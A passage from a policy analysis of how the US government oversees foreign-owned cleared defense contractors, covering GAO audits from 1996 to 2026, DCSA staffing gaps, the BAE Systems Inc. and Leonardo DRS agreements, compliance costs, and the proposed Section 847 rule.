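| SSA | More than 550 calls to the owner's country | One month |
| SSA | 47 calls to the owner's country | One month |

Much of this was legitimate, since eight of the 14 companies had business contracts with their owners that led to frequent, often daily, contact. But at the first company in the table, four or five visits would have been under way on an average day, and inspectors had little chance of learning what visitors discussed. With few exceptions, the contact reports GAO read gave only the names of the people involved and the program. Three companies kept only the forms approving the visits.

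Five companies had their foreign owners' employees working on their premises. At another company, one of the parent's foreign employees helped with a B-2 bomber computer system and could see export-controlled data, although the company had no license to allow this. GAO did not try to determine whether any classified information had leaked.

The approved directors were supposed to watch for such problems, but GAO found them active in management and security at only two companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. Directors typically attended four meetings a year, and most let the facility security officer, a company employee, approve engineers' visits. When officials suggested that directors at two companies monitor more closely, some refused, saying that people who had held important positions shouldn't have to do such detailed work.

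A security officer could still get help from attentive directors. At one SSA company, the president rejected the officer's proposal for a new security procedure. The officer complained to the outside directors, who required the procedure and let the managers think it was their own idea. GAO pointed out that another officer might not have dared to complain.

### What the owners did

At one company with a proxy agreement, the foreign parent regularly reviewed the strategic plan and budget. The parent rejected a plan at least once and said it would keep objecting until the company agreed to work with it more closely. It also used the company's staff to try to buy an American aerospace firm more than ten times the company's size. At another company, the proxy holders met twice a year and the board had not met in person for four years. The parent had chosen the chief executive, and the proxy holders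 approved the choice after asking the parent about the candidate's background.

Some foreign owners also had financial influence over their US companies. One proxy company owed its parent more than the company was worth, and a proxy holder said the company would probably have closed without the parent's loans. The rules required it to be viable on its own. An official of the Defense Investigative Service, which then did the inspections, admitted that his agency should have dealt with the debt.

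Owners under SSAs had more freedom, and some used it in ways the agreements did not prevent. Two companies had to share unclassified technology with their owners under export licenses, against their managers' wishes. One of these companies later competed for an Army contract against its owner, which was using the company's technology. Another owner replaced two company presidents in a row. The first said he lost his job for trying to enforce the SSA. The owner said the reason was poor results, and the outside directors agreed with the owner. GAO did not say who was right.

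GAO's original account of the proxy holder who became chief executive includes worse details than Verstein's retelling. The man had concealed that he was once a director of a joint venture with the owner. The inspecting agency decided he was ineligible, but he stayed on. He earned about $272,000 a year from the two jobs combined, for which he worked an average of eight days a month. When the agency investigated possible violations at the company, the proxy holders refused to let investigators interview employees without company supervision.

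The agency learned of the parent's interference with the strategic plan from an anonymous tip, which it pursued vigorously. Its routine inspections had not revealed the interference. Inspectors said they examined foreign-owned companies in nearly the same way as American-owned ones, checking things like document storage and the number of cleared employees. New guidelines in September 1994 told them to ask about the owner's role in strategy and the nature of its contacts with the company. Officials expected the added questions to double the length of an inspection, and each inspector already had about 70 facilities.

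GAO made seven specific recommendations. The Department of Defense agreed with their general aim but thought it could achieve the same results by educating and encouraging directors. GAO replied that directors had already rejected such encouragement. According to GAO's later record, the department carried out three of the seven, at least in part:

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Directors personally approve every visit by the owner's group | Refused, because the department thought delegation was often justified |
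| Directors review contact reports and interview a sample of the employees involved | Accepted, but interviews were only encouraged |
| Directors supervise a yearly security inspection of each facility | Partly accepted: companies had to report their self-inspections, but directors did not have to supervise them |
| Directors control the security officer's appointment, pay and dismissal | Mostly accepted, but not for pay |
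| Companies report the owner's financial support every year | Refused as redundant, since another form already asked for it |
| Directors certify their independence every year | Refused as unnecessary |
| Directors sign a list of specific duties and must resign if they neglect them | Refused, because directors already signed a general acknowledgment |

On financial support, GAO responded that companies had often ignored the existing form. The department has since moved closer to GAO's position, as DCSA's current proxy template requires the annual report to cover foreign creditors and income.

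### Late reports and missing counts, 2004 and 2005

The 2004 audit was about all cleared contractors. When one reported a possible loss of classified information, the Defense Security Service (DSS), by then the inspecting agency, had to decide whether a compromise had occurred and notify the agency that owned the information. GAO reviewed 93 violations. In 39 of them DSS made no decision, and in another 30 its decision did not follow its own criteria, so the files were a poor basis for counting leaks. GAO checked the notification in 16 cases, and in 11 of them DSS had taken more than 30 days to tell the agency.

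A year later, GAO turned to foreign ownership. Its auditors visited nine field offices and eight contractors, and studied 27 case files, which were not a representative sample. They found three companies whose foreign connections had gone unreported for a long time:

- One hired a foreign citizen as its president. DSS learned of this nine months later, when an inspector saw it on the company's website.
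- Another had a foreign citizen on its board for 15 months without DSS knowing. GAO's auditors discovered it themselves.
- A third reported its foreign connection 21 months after awarding a subcontract to a foreign entity.

Two other companies kept working without an agreement after foreign buyers acquired them, one for two months and the other for at least six. Officials at both said DSS had not suspended their clearances, although the manual called for it. Some field offices rarely suspended a company that was negotiating in good faith, while others said they would do so as soon as they learned of the problem. GAO did not find that classified information had leaked during these gaps.

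The rules made late reporting hard to detect. Contractors had to report changes, but the manual set no deadline and the form did not require the date of the transaction. DSS also couldn't say how many companies were under mitigation agreements. Its headquarters tracked voting trusts, proxy agreements and SSAs, but the records of security control agreements, board resolutions and limited clearances were in paper files around the country.

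Inspectors told GAO that they lacked the training to understand complicated ownership and financing. The job did not require a financial or legal background, and the field offices lacked access to a commercial database of companies that might have helped. Two inspectors had not held the required annual meetings with companies under a proxy agreement and a security control agreement.

The Department of Defense rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the last, on guidance, training and tools. In its letter, the department argued that self-reporting was the only practical way to gather this information, and compared it to how companies report their taxes. It also argued that classified information could be at risk only if cleared Americans illegally passed it on. GAO disagreed because an unidentified foreign citizen inside a cleared facility could also put secrets at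 risk. The department also overlooked the other danger in the legal test, that an owner might harm a classified contract without seeing any secrets.

The department said that fewer than 3 percent of about 12,000 cleared contractors had any mitigation measure. GAO asked how the department could know this when nobody collected the figures.

DSS eventually adopted much of the advice anyway. It set up a headquarters unit for foreign ownership in 2008, and GAO now lists six of the eight recommendations as implemented. The department refused the other two, which were to record how long companies operate before an agreement takes effect and to analyze companies' annual reports and meetings together with counterintelligence data. That left the department without some of the best evidence it could have had on whether the agreements work.

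In 2007, GAO added the protection of critical technologies to its list of high-risk areas across the government. In its 2008 testimony to Congress, *Department of Defense*, GAO attributed this partly to continued weaknesses in the industrial security program.

### More expertise, too few inspectors, 2018

In 2005 the government could not count the companies that had mitigation agreements. By June 2017 it counted about 630 among more than 12,000 cleared facilities, or just over 5 percent, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018). The number may have grown since 2005, or the department's earlier figure may have been too low.

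Legal, business and intelligence specialists at DSS headquarters now analyzed ownership, and a weekly bulletin alerted field offices to deals that might require an agreement. Inspectors told GAO that this helped them spot foreign buyers sooner, so DSS no longer relied entirely on companies to report them. But the average time to approve and put in place a mitigation plan rose from 93 days in DSS's 2015 report to Congress to 204 days in its 2017 report. Officials blamed more complicated agreements and the number of offices involved.

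DSS also admitted that it had been unable to review about 60 percent of all cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. An average field office had eight inspectors for about 470 facilities. The 60 percent figure probably overstates the share of foreign-owned companies that went unreviewed, because facilities with mitigation agreements were among the first DSS scheduled. But DSS was about to test an approach that would instead give priority to facilities with critical technologies under serious threat. A foreign-owned company doing less sensitive work could then have lost its priority.

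### The position in April 2026

GAO's latest audit found that DCSA has largely recovered from the pandemic but still can't do all the reviews its own rules require. The auditors examined the agency's data and held 12 focus groups with 80 of its regional staff.

| Fiscal year | Security reviews completed |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 4,634 |

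The guidelines called for 9,611 reviews in 2023, and DCSA completed about 38 percent of them. GAO did not publish the number due in 2025. If it was similar, DCSA completed a little under half that year. The 2025 total equals about 37 percent of all cleared facilities, no better than the roughly 40 percent that DSS reviewed in 2016.

In June 2023, DCSA's director told the Pentagon that the agency had the resources for only 25 to 30 percent of the oversight it was supposed to do. The director recommended adding 436 field staff and offered two cheaper options. By September 2025 the Under Secretary's office had adopted none of the three, and its officials said the request lacked supporting data. DCSA's industrial security staff grew by 76 that year, to 479, but more than half the increase went to headquarters, partly to prepare for a coming rise in ownership reviews. The field staff was only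 about 3 percent larger than in 2021.

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. If this is a multiplier, a site where inspectors would have found ten vulnerabilities on time would have 15 to 25 a year later. Participants in ten of the 12 focus groups also thought that long gaps between reviews increased the risk. But GAO did not test DCSA's figure, and DCSA had an interest in showing that it needed more inspectors. Problems plausibly accumulate when nobody visits, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

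DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. By September the agency had closed 576, taking 67 days on average. It also recorded 1,032 open vulnerabilities, most commonly in companies' procedures and training. These totals cover all cleared contractors, and GAO did not report how many involved foreign-owned ones.

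The audit has only a few findings about foreign ownership. Facilities with mitigation agreements are due for a review every 12 months, whether or not they hold classified material. American-owned facilities that hold none are due every 18 months. DCSA's 2024 guidance treated a gap of more than 18 months between reviews at a foreign-owned facility as a key risk, but GAO did not report how many had gone that long. About 45 percent of these facilities are in the Mid-Atlantic, one of DCSA's four regions, so a staff shortage there would affect them more than a national average suggests.

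Foreign-owned facilities also avoid one of the program's weakest parts, a national center set up in 2019 that oversees about 5,000 sites with no classified material and no foreign ownership problem. In June 2025 the center had 58 staff, and participants in all 12 focus groups criticized it. It was meant to free regional inspectors for harder cases, which should have included foreign-owned companies, but some inspectors said they also had to fix problems at the center's sites.

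Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's database accepts only one self-reported change from a company at a time and that approval can take a year, so a company that reports a new foreign shareholder on time may have trouble reporting a new director a month later. DCSA is building a replacement but did not ask its field staff or industry what they needed before writing the requirements. It expects to finish the last part of the replacement in fiscal year 2028.

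This time the department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including one for a plan to address the staff shortage. The plan doesn't have to involve hiring, since GAO said the department could also give the military services more of the work or lengthen the time between reviews. Officials were considering both. Longer intervals would raise the share of required reviews that DCSA completes, even if it made no more visits than before.

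### What the audits can't show

Most of these figures measure the work of inspectors, such as whether reviews were on time, and don't show whether foreign owners obtained anything they shouldn't have. The 1996 report has the best evidence of owners interfering, but it covers only 14 companies and is 30 years old. According to Inside Defense, a Pentagon Inspector General's report assessed how well mitigation works across cleared industry, but the findings Inside Defense summarized were about unclear roles in national interest determinations.

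Even the violation figures are weak evidence about owners. A data spill usually means an employee put a file on the wrong system, which could happen at any contractor. If foreign-owned facilities had violations at the same rate as the rest, they would account for about 40 of the 815. A higher number wouldn't necessarily mean they were less secure, because they are supposed to get more frequent reviews and inspectors may find more as a result. Nobody has published a comparison with American-owned companies that adjusts for how often each is reviewed.

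The worst cases may also be secret. The 1996 report was the unclassified version of a classified one. Officials told GAO that they could not always acknowledge that a special access contract existed, so GAO couldn't be sure it knew of every foreign-owned company doing highly classified work. GAO also warned that companies targeted by foreign intelligence might never find out.

GAO gave one troubling example from the late 1980s, when an allied country's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently to steal technology for a struggling company at home. That company also owned an American contractor that did top secret work under a proxy agreement. GAO did not report any theft from the contractor. The agreement may have prevented it, the owner may have found it easier to steal elsewhere, or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

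Even if every leak were detected and 630 facilities went a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as three leaks a year across all of them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would not be very reassuring for a frontier AI firm, where a single theft of a model could do lasting damage.

### What data would settle the question

DCSA could answer much of this with information that it or the companies already have. It would need to record, for each cleared facility:

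- when a foreign interest gained power over the company, when the company reported it and when an agreement took effect
- which violations exposed information to the owner's group, as opposed to someone else
- every known attempt by the owner to influence classified work, including through budgets and appointments
- which counterintelligence cases involved the company or its owner

It could then compare foreign-owned facilities with American-owned ones that are of similar size, do similar work and were last reviewed at about the same time. If secrets leaked equally often from both groups, and rarely reached the foreign owners, that would be good evidence that the agreements control the extra risk from foreign ownership. The government could publish the totals without naming companies or programs.

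Comparing the different agreements would be harder. If companies with proxy agreements had more problems than those with SSAs, that might be because DCSA required the stricter form for riskier owners. Companies that switch forms would allow a better comparison, because the owner stays the same. One Swiss-owned company among GAO's 14 switched from an SSA to a proxy agreement during the audit. There are probably too few switches to measure the effect on leaks, but they could show whether owners contact the company and try to influence it less after they lose their board seats.

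These comparisons would still miss problems that companies don't report and inspectors don't notice. DCSA could estimate how many by randomly choosing some facilities from both ownership groups each year for a much deeper review. Inspectors would read emails with affiliates, or with major shareholders at American-owned companies, and interview engineers without managers present. They would then count how many of the problems they found were already in DCSA's files.

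## What do BAE Systems Inc. and Leonardo DRS show?

GAO rarely named the companies it audited, so readers can't use its reports to follow any one owner over the years. Two of the largest foreign-owned contractors are easier to follow because their parent companies are publicly traded, and one of the contractors is too. BAE Systems Inc.'s British owner keeps its votes under an SSA, while Leonardo DRS's Italian owner gave up its votes under a proxy agreement.

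### BAE Systems Inc.

BAE Systems Inc. is the American subsidiary of BAE Systems plc, an arms maker listed in London. The group's sales were £28.3 billion in 2024, according to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). More than 40 percent of those sales were in the United States, the group's largest market, so the American business is several times the size of DRS.

BAE Systems plc built BAE Systems Inc. largely by buying American companies. In 2000 it bought Sanders, Lockheed Martin's electronic warfare unit. It bought United Defense, maker of the Bradley fighting vehicle, in 2005 and Armor Holdings, a maker of armored trucks, in 2007. In 2024 it paid about $5.5 billion for Ball Aerospace, which builds satellites and sensors.

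The government's approval of these purchases is some of the better evidence for the SSA. Officials reviewing the later ones could read classified files on BAE's conduct after the earlier ones, and they still let it take on more secret work. But they may also have wanted another large company to bid against Lockheed Martin and its rivals, so their approval doesn't prove that BAE had a clean record.

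The parties to the SSA are the US government, the American company and the British parent. BAE Systems says the outside directors help oversee compliance with US security and export rules. The recent chairs of the board have all been prominent former officials. Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, was chair from 2012 until the end of 2021, when BAE Systems announced that Kelly Ayotte, a former senator, would succeed him. Jonathan Greenert, an admiral who once headed the US Navy, took over in 2024. He had been on the board since April 2016, according to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*. Former officials like these can reach people at the Pentagon, which helps the company make sales as well as follow the rules.

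Mike Turner, then chief executive of BAE Systems, said in 2006 that he and the other British leaders saw only the American business's financial results and could not see many of its technologies and programs. An SSA doesn't require quite that much separation, and Turner had a commercial reason to reassure the Pentagon. Still, he probably wouldn't have told shareholders this if it were badly wrong.

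### The Inspector General's withdrawn report

On March 6, 2008, the Pentagon's Inspector General issued a report on how well BAE and the government were protecting classified technology for the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35. Lockheed Martin led the program, and BAE was one of its foreign partners. The report became public that May, after the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

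The Inspector General's main conclusion was that unauthorized access at BAE's sites and in its computers might have compromised the F-35's advanced aviation and weapons technology. Environmental News Network's *Pentagon inspector faults U.S. oversight of BAE* quoted the auditors' concern that BAE and its subsidiaries were also working on competing aircraft, including the Eurofighter Typhoon. Engineers on those projects could have found the F-35 technology useful even if they weren't spies.

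The auditors also criticized DSS, which was supposed to inspect BAE, as too deferential when the company refused to hand over information that a security agreement required, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Security Oversight Lacking, Says IG*.

BAE disputed the findings. The Independent's *BAE technology may have been 'compromised', says Pentagon* called the exchange "a war of words" and noted that the auditors had cited no leaks.

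The Inspector General then withdrew the report. In a memo dated October 23, 2008, Paul Granetto, the office's principal assistant for auditing, wrote that it had lacked "sufficient appropriate evidence to support the report conclusion", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD IG Gives Mea Culpa*. Center for Public Integrity's *IG hopes report will just go away* (2008) noted that inspectors general rarely withdraw a finished report. The DoD Office of Inspector General removed the report from its website but still lists the title, with a note directing readers to the withdrawal memo.

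The case therefore shouldn't count as a known breach. The report originally concluded only that secrets "may" have been compromised, and the Inspector General decided that the evidence didn't support even that. This doesn't show that the secrets were safe, and if BAE did keep records from its inspectors, the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. The report's criticism of DSS is more credible than the rest, because GAO had found serious weaknesses in the agency's oversight three years earlier, but the Inspector General withdrew the whole report.

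A later case did establish that the parent had deceived the US government, though on a different subject. In March 2010 BAE Systems plc pleaded guilty in an American court to a conspiracy that included violating export control law and making false statements about its program for preventing bribery. It paid a $400 million fine. Prosecutors did not charge the American subsidiary, which kept its SSA and its contracts. This suggests that officials trusted the separation between the two companies more than they trusted the parent, or needed the subsidiary too much to punish it for the parent's crime.

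### How DRS came to have a proxy agreement

In May 2008, Finmeccanica, as Leonardo was then called, agreed to buy DRS Technologies, an American defense electronics company, for about $5.2 billion, including $1.2 billion of debt. DRS earned about 90 percent of its revenue from the US government, according to Mediobanca's *Finmeccanica acquires US-based group DRS Technologies*. The companies said in their announcement, which Defense Industrial Base (2008) reproduced, that they would propose an SSA, with a board made up mostly of US citizens who held security clearances. Field Technologies Magazine's *Finmeccanica Completes Acquisition Of DRS Technologies For $5.2 Billion* (2008) reported in October that the deal had received all required regulatory approvals.

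By early 2021 DRS had a proxy agreement and was revising it because Leonardo planned to sell some of its DRS shares to the public. Leonardo DRS filed the revised text, the *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement*, with its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021). The first group of proxy holders in that text had terms ending in 2020, before the filing, so DRS had probably switched to a proxy agreement some time earlier.

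The Italian state's stake is the most likely reason for the switch. The state owns about 30.2 percent of Leonardo, and Leonardo DRS's *Form 10-K* for 2025 disclosed that some US regulators consider DRS to be controlled by a foreign government, partly because of that stake and partly because of how Leonardo is governed. Under a proxy agreement, such a company does not need the waiver otherwise required for contracts involving proscribed information. DRS makes electronic warfare and intelligence equipment, so it would have had a lot to gain. But the Italian state was already the largest shareholder in 2008, so its stake does not explain why the parties first planned to do without a proxy agreement.

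DRS signed a commitment letter in early 2021 that let it operate under an interim version of the revised agreement, but DCSA did not approve the final version until March 2025. Leonardo's 2021 share sale did not go ahead, but DRS joined Nasdaq in November 2022 by merging with RADA, an Israeli radar company. Its shares then traded publicly for more than two years while its basic security agreement was still provisional.

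### A proxy board with the owner's candidates on it

Leonardo now owns about 71 percent of DRS through an American holding company, and the public owns the rest. The proxy holders vote Leonardo's shares, so they can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. DRS must have at least five proxy holders, two more than DCSA's template requires. The signers of the 2025 agreement included George Casey, a former Army chief of staff, and Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser.

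The rest of the board has stronger ties to the owner than the template allows. The proxy holders fill up to four other seats, including the chief executive's, but they must choose from candidates proposed by Leonardo's holding company. A candidate who has worked for Leonardo or done business with it can join if DCSA agrees in advance. With four other directors on the board, the five proxy holders have a majority of one.

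Under the 2025 version, the proxy holders could lose that majority. DRS and the holding company can agree to enlarge the board, provided that there are at least as many proxy holders as other directors. On a board of five and five, the proxy holders could block a proposal but would need another director's vote to pass one. They could refuse to let DRS agree to the enlargement, so the danger is small as long as they recognize the risk beforehand.

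Choosing the candidates for chief executive gives an owner considerable power, because it doesn't have to give orders if everyone on the shortlist already shares its plans. When DRS appointed William Lynn, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as chief executive in 2012, Finmeccanica's *DRS Technologies appoints William J. Lynn Chairman and Chief Executive Officer* (2012) called the appointment "a key element" of the group's strategy for its American defense business. Lynn was not a foreign agent, and he later ran DRS under the proxy agreement for years.

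### What Leonardo can still decide

Leonardo's holding company keeps the owner's usual vetoes, including one over large acquisitions and disposals. The limits are 2 percent of the previous year's revenue for a single deal and 5 percent for the year's deals combined. DRS had revenue of about $3.65 billion in 2025, so the limits for 2026 are roughly $73 million and $182 million. DRS can therefore buy a small supplier without the holding company's consent, but would need that consent to buy a serious competitor.

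The limits cover intellectual property too. In 2025 DRS agreed to license laser technology to a quantum computing company for ten years. 9colonne's *Leonardo's U.S. subsidiary DRS earns $278 million profit in 2025* valued the deal at €100 million, well above that year's limit of about $65 million. If the license was outside the ordinary course of business, the proxy holders needed Leonardo's consent if it was exclusive or if the technology was related to defense. In the defense case, they needed consent whatever the license's value.

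DRS also needs the owner's approval to borrow beyond a target level of debt. Its board sets the target in the company's operating plan, so the proxy holders have some control over when the owner can veto borrowing.

Under a separate cooperation agreement, which the parties revised in June 2025, DRS also needs the holding company's consent to create a new class of stock, leave a stock exchange, change its auditor or make material changes to its accounting policies. These vetoes mostly protect an investor that has to include DRS in its own accounts. DRS described Leonardo's power over dividends inconsistently. In one part of its annual report, it said that the proxy holders only had to consult the holding company, and in another that a cash dividend required Leonardo's consent.

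Leonardo can also learn a lot about DRS, which may share financial data including its budget planning, material investment decisions and reserves for legal and program risks. DRS must follow Leonardo's written group policies on matters such as financial planning, auditing and ethics, unless they conflict with the proxy agreement, US law or normal practice for a listed American company. Leonardo can therefore follow the budget openly and ask questions about it, although GAO treated a parent's regular budget reviews as a problem in 1996. Leonardo has no right to reject the budget, but a chief executive can usually tell from an owner's questions what the owner wants changed.

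This arrangement is looser than the term "proxy agreement" suggests. Leonardo's everyday influence is somewhere between that of the silent beneficiary the regulation describes and that of an owner with an SSA. Voting is still the main difference between Leonardo and an SSA owner. If Leonardo wanted DRS to drop a product, it could propose sympathetic directors and ask pointed questions, but it couldn't vote for the change.

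### The public shareholders

People who buy DRS shares on Nasdaq can't outvote the proxy holders, who control 71 percent of the votes. In an ordinary company with a controlling owner, minority shareholders worry that the owner will use its votes to enrich itself, for instance by making the company buy its parts at inflated prices. At DRS, Leonardo doesn't cast its own votes, and the security committee must approve its commercial contracts with the company. The proxy agreement therefore probably protects minority shareholders fairly well against this kind of abuse, though it wasn't designed to.

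They are more exposed in other ways. The proxy holders must put the US national interest ahead of any shareholder's profits. The agreement also requires them to protect the legitimate economic interests of "the Shareholder", defined as Leonardo's holding company. DRS told investors that this duty covers its stockholders generally. This is probably right in practice, because the agreement requires the proxy holders to respect their fiduciary duties, which directors owe to all shareholders under Delaware law.

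DRS's charter also lets Leonardo keep business opportunities that DRS might have wanted, and treats anyone who becomes a stockholder as having consented to this. If both companies want to buy the same sensor firm, Leonardo can buy it and compete with DRS. The proxy holders can't do much about that, because their powers cover only what DRS does.

Leonardo could get its votes back by selling enough shares. The proxy agreement ends automatically if its stake in Leonardo DRS falls below 50 percent and DCSA decides the company no longer needs the agreement's protections. DCSA could instead ask for a lighter agreement, such as an SCA. Otherwise, the current term runs until March 2030.

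### The two companies compared

| | BAE Systems Inc. | Leonardo DRS |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A listed British company in which the British government holds a special share | A listed Italian company, about 30 percent state-owned, holds about 71 percent; the public holds the rest |
| Agreement | SSA | Proxy agreement, though the parties first proposed an SSA |
| Who votes the owner's shares | The owner | At least five approved US citizens |
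| Size | Most of the group's US sales, which are over 40 percent of £28.3 billion (2024) | Revenue of about $3.65 billion (2025) |
| Known security failures | None confirmed | Lapses in compliance, without details or sanctions |

Both companies have done well commercially. DRS's revenue grew by 13 percent in 2025, and its net profit grew by 31 percent to $278 million. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $913 million, according to Janes. At the end of June 2025, its publicly held shares were worth about $3.5 billion, which implies that Leonardo's stake was worth around $8.5 billion. Leonardo paid $5.2 billion for the whole company in 2008, including debt, and has since sold some of its shares. The return over 17 years is unspectacular, but an owner without votes has clearly made money. How much Leonardo would have earned with full control is unknown.

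The companies' security records are harder to compare because so little about them is public. DRS disclosed that audits had "at times" found that it had not strictly complied with its proxy agreement or other security requirements, and that the government had never sanctioned it for this. These lapses were probably minor, perhaps late paperwork or an unapproved visit. BAE may have had similar lapses without telling investors.

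The lack of sanctions might mean that officials were reluctant to punish a breach, rather than that there was none. The agreement's penalties for a material breach are all drastic, and Leonardo DRS supplies the electric propulsion for the Columbia class, the Navy's new ballistic missile submarines. An official who found a moderately serious breach might not want to delay the submarines over it.

### Did anyone ever test the agreements?

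Neither company appears to have betrayed American secrets to its owner. The agreements may be the reason, but the owners may also have had no wish to cheat. Britain and Italy are close military allies of the United States and partners in the F-35 program. BAE and Leonardo would also have a great deal to lose. DRS still earns 80 percent of its revenue from the US government, so a serious breach could destroy most of the value of Leonardo's stake. If the owners had no wish to cheat, they would have behaved much the same had they only signed a promise to be careful.

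This explanation is persuasive, particularly because the government chooses which owners get an agreement. It turns away the buyers it trusts least, so the companies with agreements are those that officials already expected to follow the rules. Thomson-CSF's bid failed even though France was an ally.

A rough calculation shows that the companies' good behavior is only weak evidence that their agreements work. Suppose the chance that no serious breach by the owner would become public in 18 years was 95 percent with an effective agreement, and 85 percent with a useless agreement and a friendly owner. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after 18 years with no such breach made public, be only about 53 percent confident that the agreement worked. The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar answer, because a clean public record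 is likely in both cases.

The explanation has weaknesses. Allied governments spy on American companies, as GAO's case from the 1980s showed. The two owners also have a use for American technology. Both helped build the Eurofighter, and they are now developing a new combat aircraft with Japan that will compete with American ones for export orders. British and Italian engineers have therefore had an ordinary commercial motive for years to learn how American jammers work, even if nobody in London or Rome wanted to harm the United States.

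Dependence on the Pentagon also encourages compliance partly through the agreement. Pentagon sales give the owner a reason to comply, while the agreement defines compliance and puts the owner's investment at risk by setting out what the government can do after a breach. Without the agreement, an owner could argue that its visits and emails were normal contact with a subsidiary. This arrangement probably works well for routine matters such as visits and shared networks, which come up every week at companies of this size.

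The two companies offer much less evidence about how the agreements would work in a real conflict between governments, because no such dispute appears to have become public at either one. If Washington and Rome fell out over a war, for example, the Italian government, Leonardo's largest shareholder, might press it to have DRS slow its deliveries to the US Navy. The proxy holders would have to refuse, and Leonardo would have to choose between upsetting the Italian government and endangering its American business. In such a dispute, the Pentagon's share of sales would matter as much as the wording of the agreement. An owner whose American company sold mostly to commercial customers could give up the classified contracts, take back its votes and still have a profitable business.

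## What do the rules cost, and how are they being changed?

Whether a foreign owner would give up classified work to get its votes back depends partly on what its agreement costs. Nobody appears to have published a full estimate for any type of agreement, and there are figures for only two of the main costs.

| Cost | Best available figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for each outside director or proxy holder | Usually less than $100,000 a year, sometimes perhaps $200,000 | Verstein's interviews |
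| Separate networks, offices and security staff | None | |
| Savings lost because the company can't share services with its group | None | |
| Time to approve an agreement and put it in place | 204 days on average | DSS's 2017 report to Congress |
| A lower price when the owner sells | None | |

Three outside directors at $50,000 each cost $150,000 a year. That is negligible for a company the size of BAE Systems Inc., but it is 5 percent of revenue for a startup with $3 million in revenue. A security officer and a separate email server also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the agreements probably burden small firms most.

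DCSA could fill one of the gaps in the table fairly easily by publishing a total for lost savings. It already has the raw numbers, because a company's affiliated operations plan has to state what it would cost the company to do each shared job itself.

A company that already had a clearance could usually keep it during the negotiations, so the 204 days didn't necessarily stop it from winning new contracts. But a startup seeking its first clearance and spending $500,000 a month would have used up more than $3 million in that time.

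The effect on the sale price is the hardest cost to measure. If an agreement costs a company $1 million a year and buyers pay ten times annual profit, the sale price falls by $10 million. It may fall further if bidders stay away because they can't inspect the classified contracts.

### Do investors stay away?

Thomson-CSF is the best-known buyer to have withdrawn after the Pentagon demanded a voting trust or proxy agreement, and that deal had other problems. BAE Systems has kept buying American defense companies under its SSA. Foreign investors in general are still interested in sensitive American technology. MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*, a local news report on the committee's annual figures, gives a figure of 166 reviewed acquisitions of critical-technology companies in 2025. But most of those companies probably had no clearance, and the count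 excludes investors who never made an offer.

Worries about small technology firms mostly concern venture capital. A venture fund's managers, the general partners, invest money from limited partners, who may include foreign pension funds or governments. The SF 328 includes questions about both groups, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But a startup may not know who its fund's limited partners are, and the fund may have promised them confidentiality.

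Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), expects the reform now under way to make deals riskier and more laborious for venture capital and private equity investors. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations, warns that it could discourage commercial firms from doing defense work, but offers no figures. Both predictions are plausible, although Goodwin sells advice on the rules and the firms CODSIA represents would have to follow them. A founder with similar offers from an American fund and a foreign one has a good reason to take the American money, so some of the cost may come as worse financing terms rather than failed deals.

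### Section 847

In December 2019 Congress began extending the system beyond classified work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the Department of Defense to find out who owns the companies that hold its contracts worth more than $5 million, even if they never handle classified information. According to the law firm Covington, policymakers saw a gap in how the system covered unclassified but sensitive work, such as cybersecurity systems.

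A second law required the department to revise its acquisition rules by July 1, 2021, according to Wifcon's *Modifications to Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*. The department published a proposed rule on May 7, 2026, almost five years after the deadline.

In between, on May 13, 2024, DoD (2024) put an internal procedure, Instruction 5205.87, into effect. Before an office chooses between bidders, it asks DCSA to review those still under consideration. DCSA has 25 working days to report any foreign influence and propose a remedy, but the part of the department that is buying makes the decision. If it decides that no remedy would work, the company can't get the contract. Otherwise, the company agrees to the remedy before the award and has 90 calendar days after the award to put it in place. DCSA then checks on the company every year.

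Crowell & Moring's *Why Should They Have All the Fun?* (2024) pointed out that DCSA has 90 working days (about four months) after the award to execute the final measures. A company's deadline for carrying out an agreement could therefore pass before DCSA has finished the agreement.

### The proposed rule of May 2026

The instruction binds officials, and the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) would bind companies through their contracts. A contracting officer could not award, modify or extend a contract worth more than $5 million unless DCSA's online system listed the company as "eligible". The same threshold would apply to subcontractors at every level, and the contractor directly above each one would have to make sure it was eligible.

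To qualify, a company would submit the SF 328 and contact details for each foreign beneficial owner, meaning a person or entity that owns or controls part of the company, directly or through others. If officials found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a remedy and carry it out within 90 days of the award. During the contract, it would have three business days to report a change of ownership that might put it or a subcontractor under FOCI.

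The new test for FOCI is close to the existing one, but it refers to "sensitive data, systems, or processes" instead of classified information, and the contract that the owner could harm doesn't have to be classified. A foreign owner who could close the only factory that makes an unclassified radar part would meet the test.

The new system would still differ from the classified program in several ways (DCSA, *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847*; Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, *Got It Covered?*, 2026).

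| | Classified program | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companies that need access to classified information | Contracts and subcontracts over $5 million, except most commercial ones |
| DCSA's review | After the contract award | Before the contract award |
| Who decides on a remedy | DCSA | The buying side of the department, with advice from DCSA |
| If the company is under FOCI | It must have a remedy | The department may accept the risk |
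| What the remedy covers | The whole company | One contract at a time |

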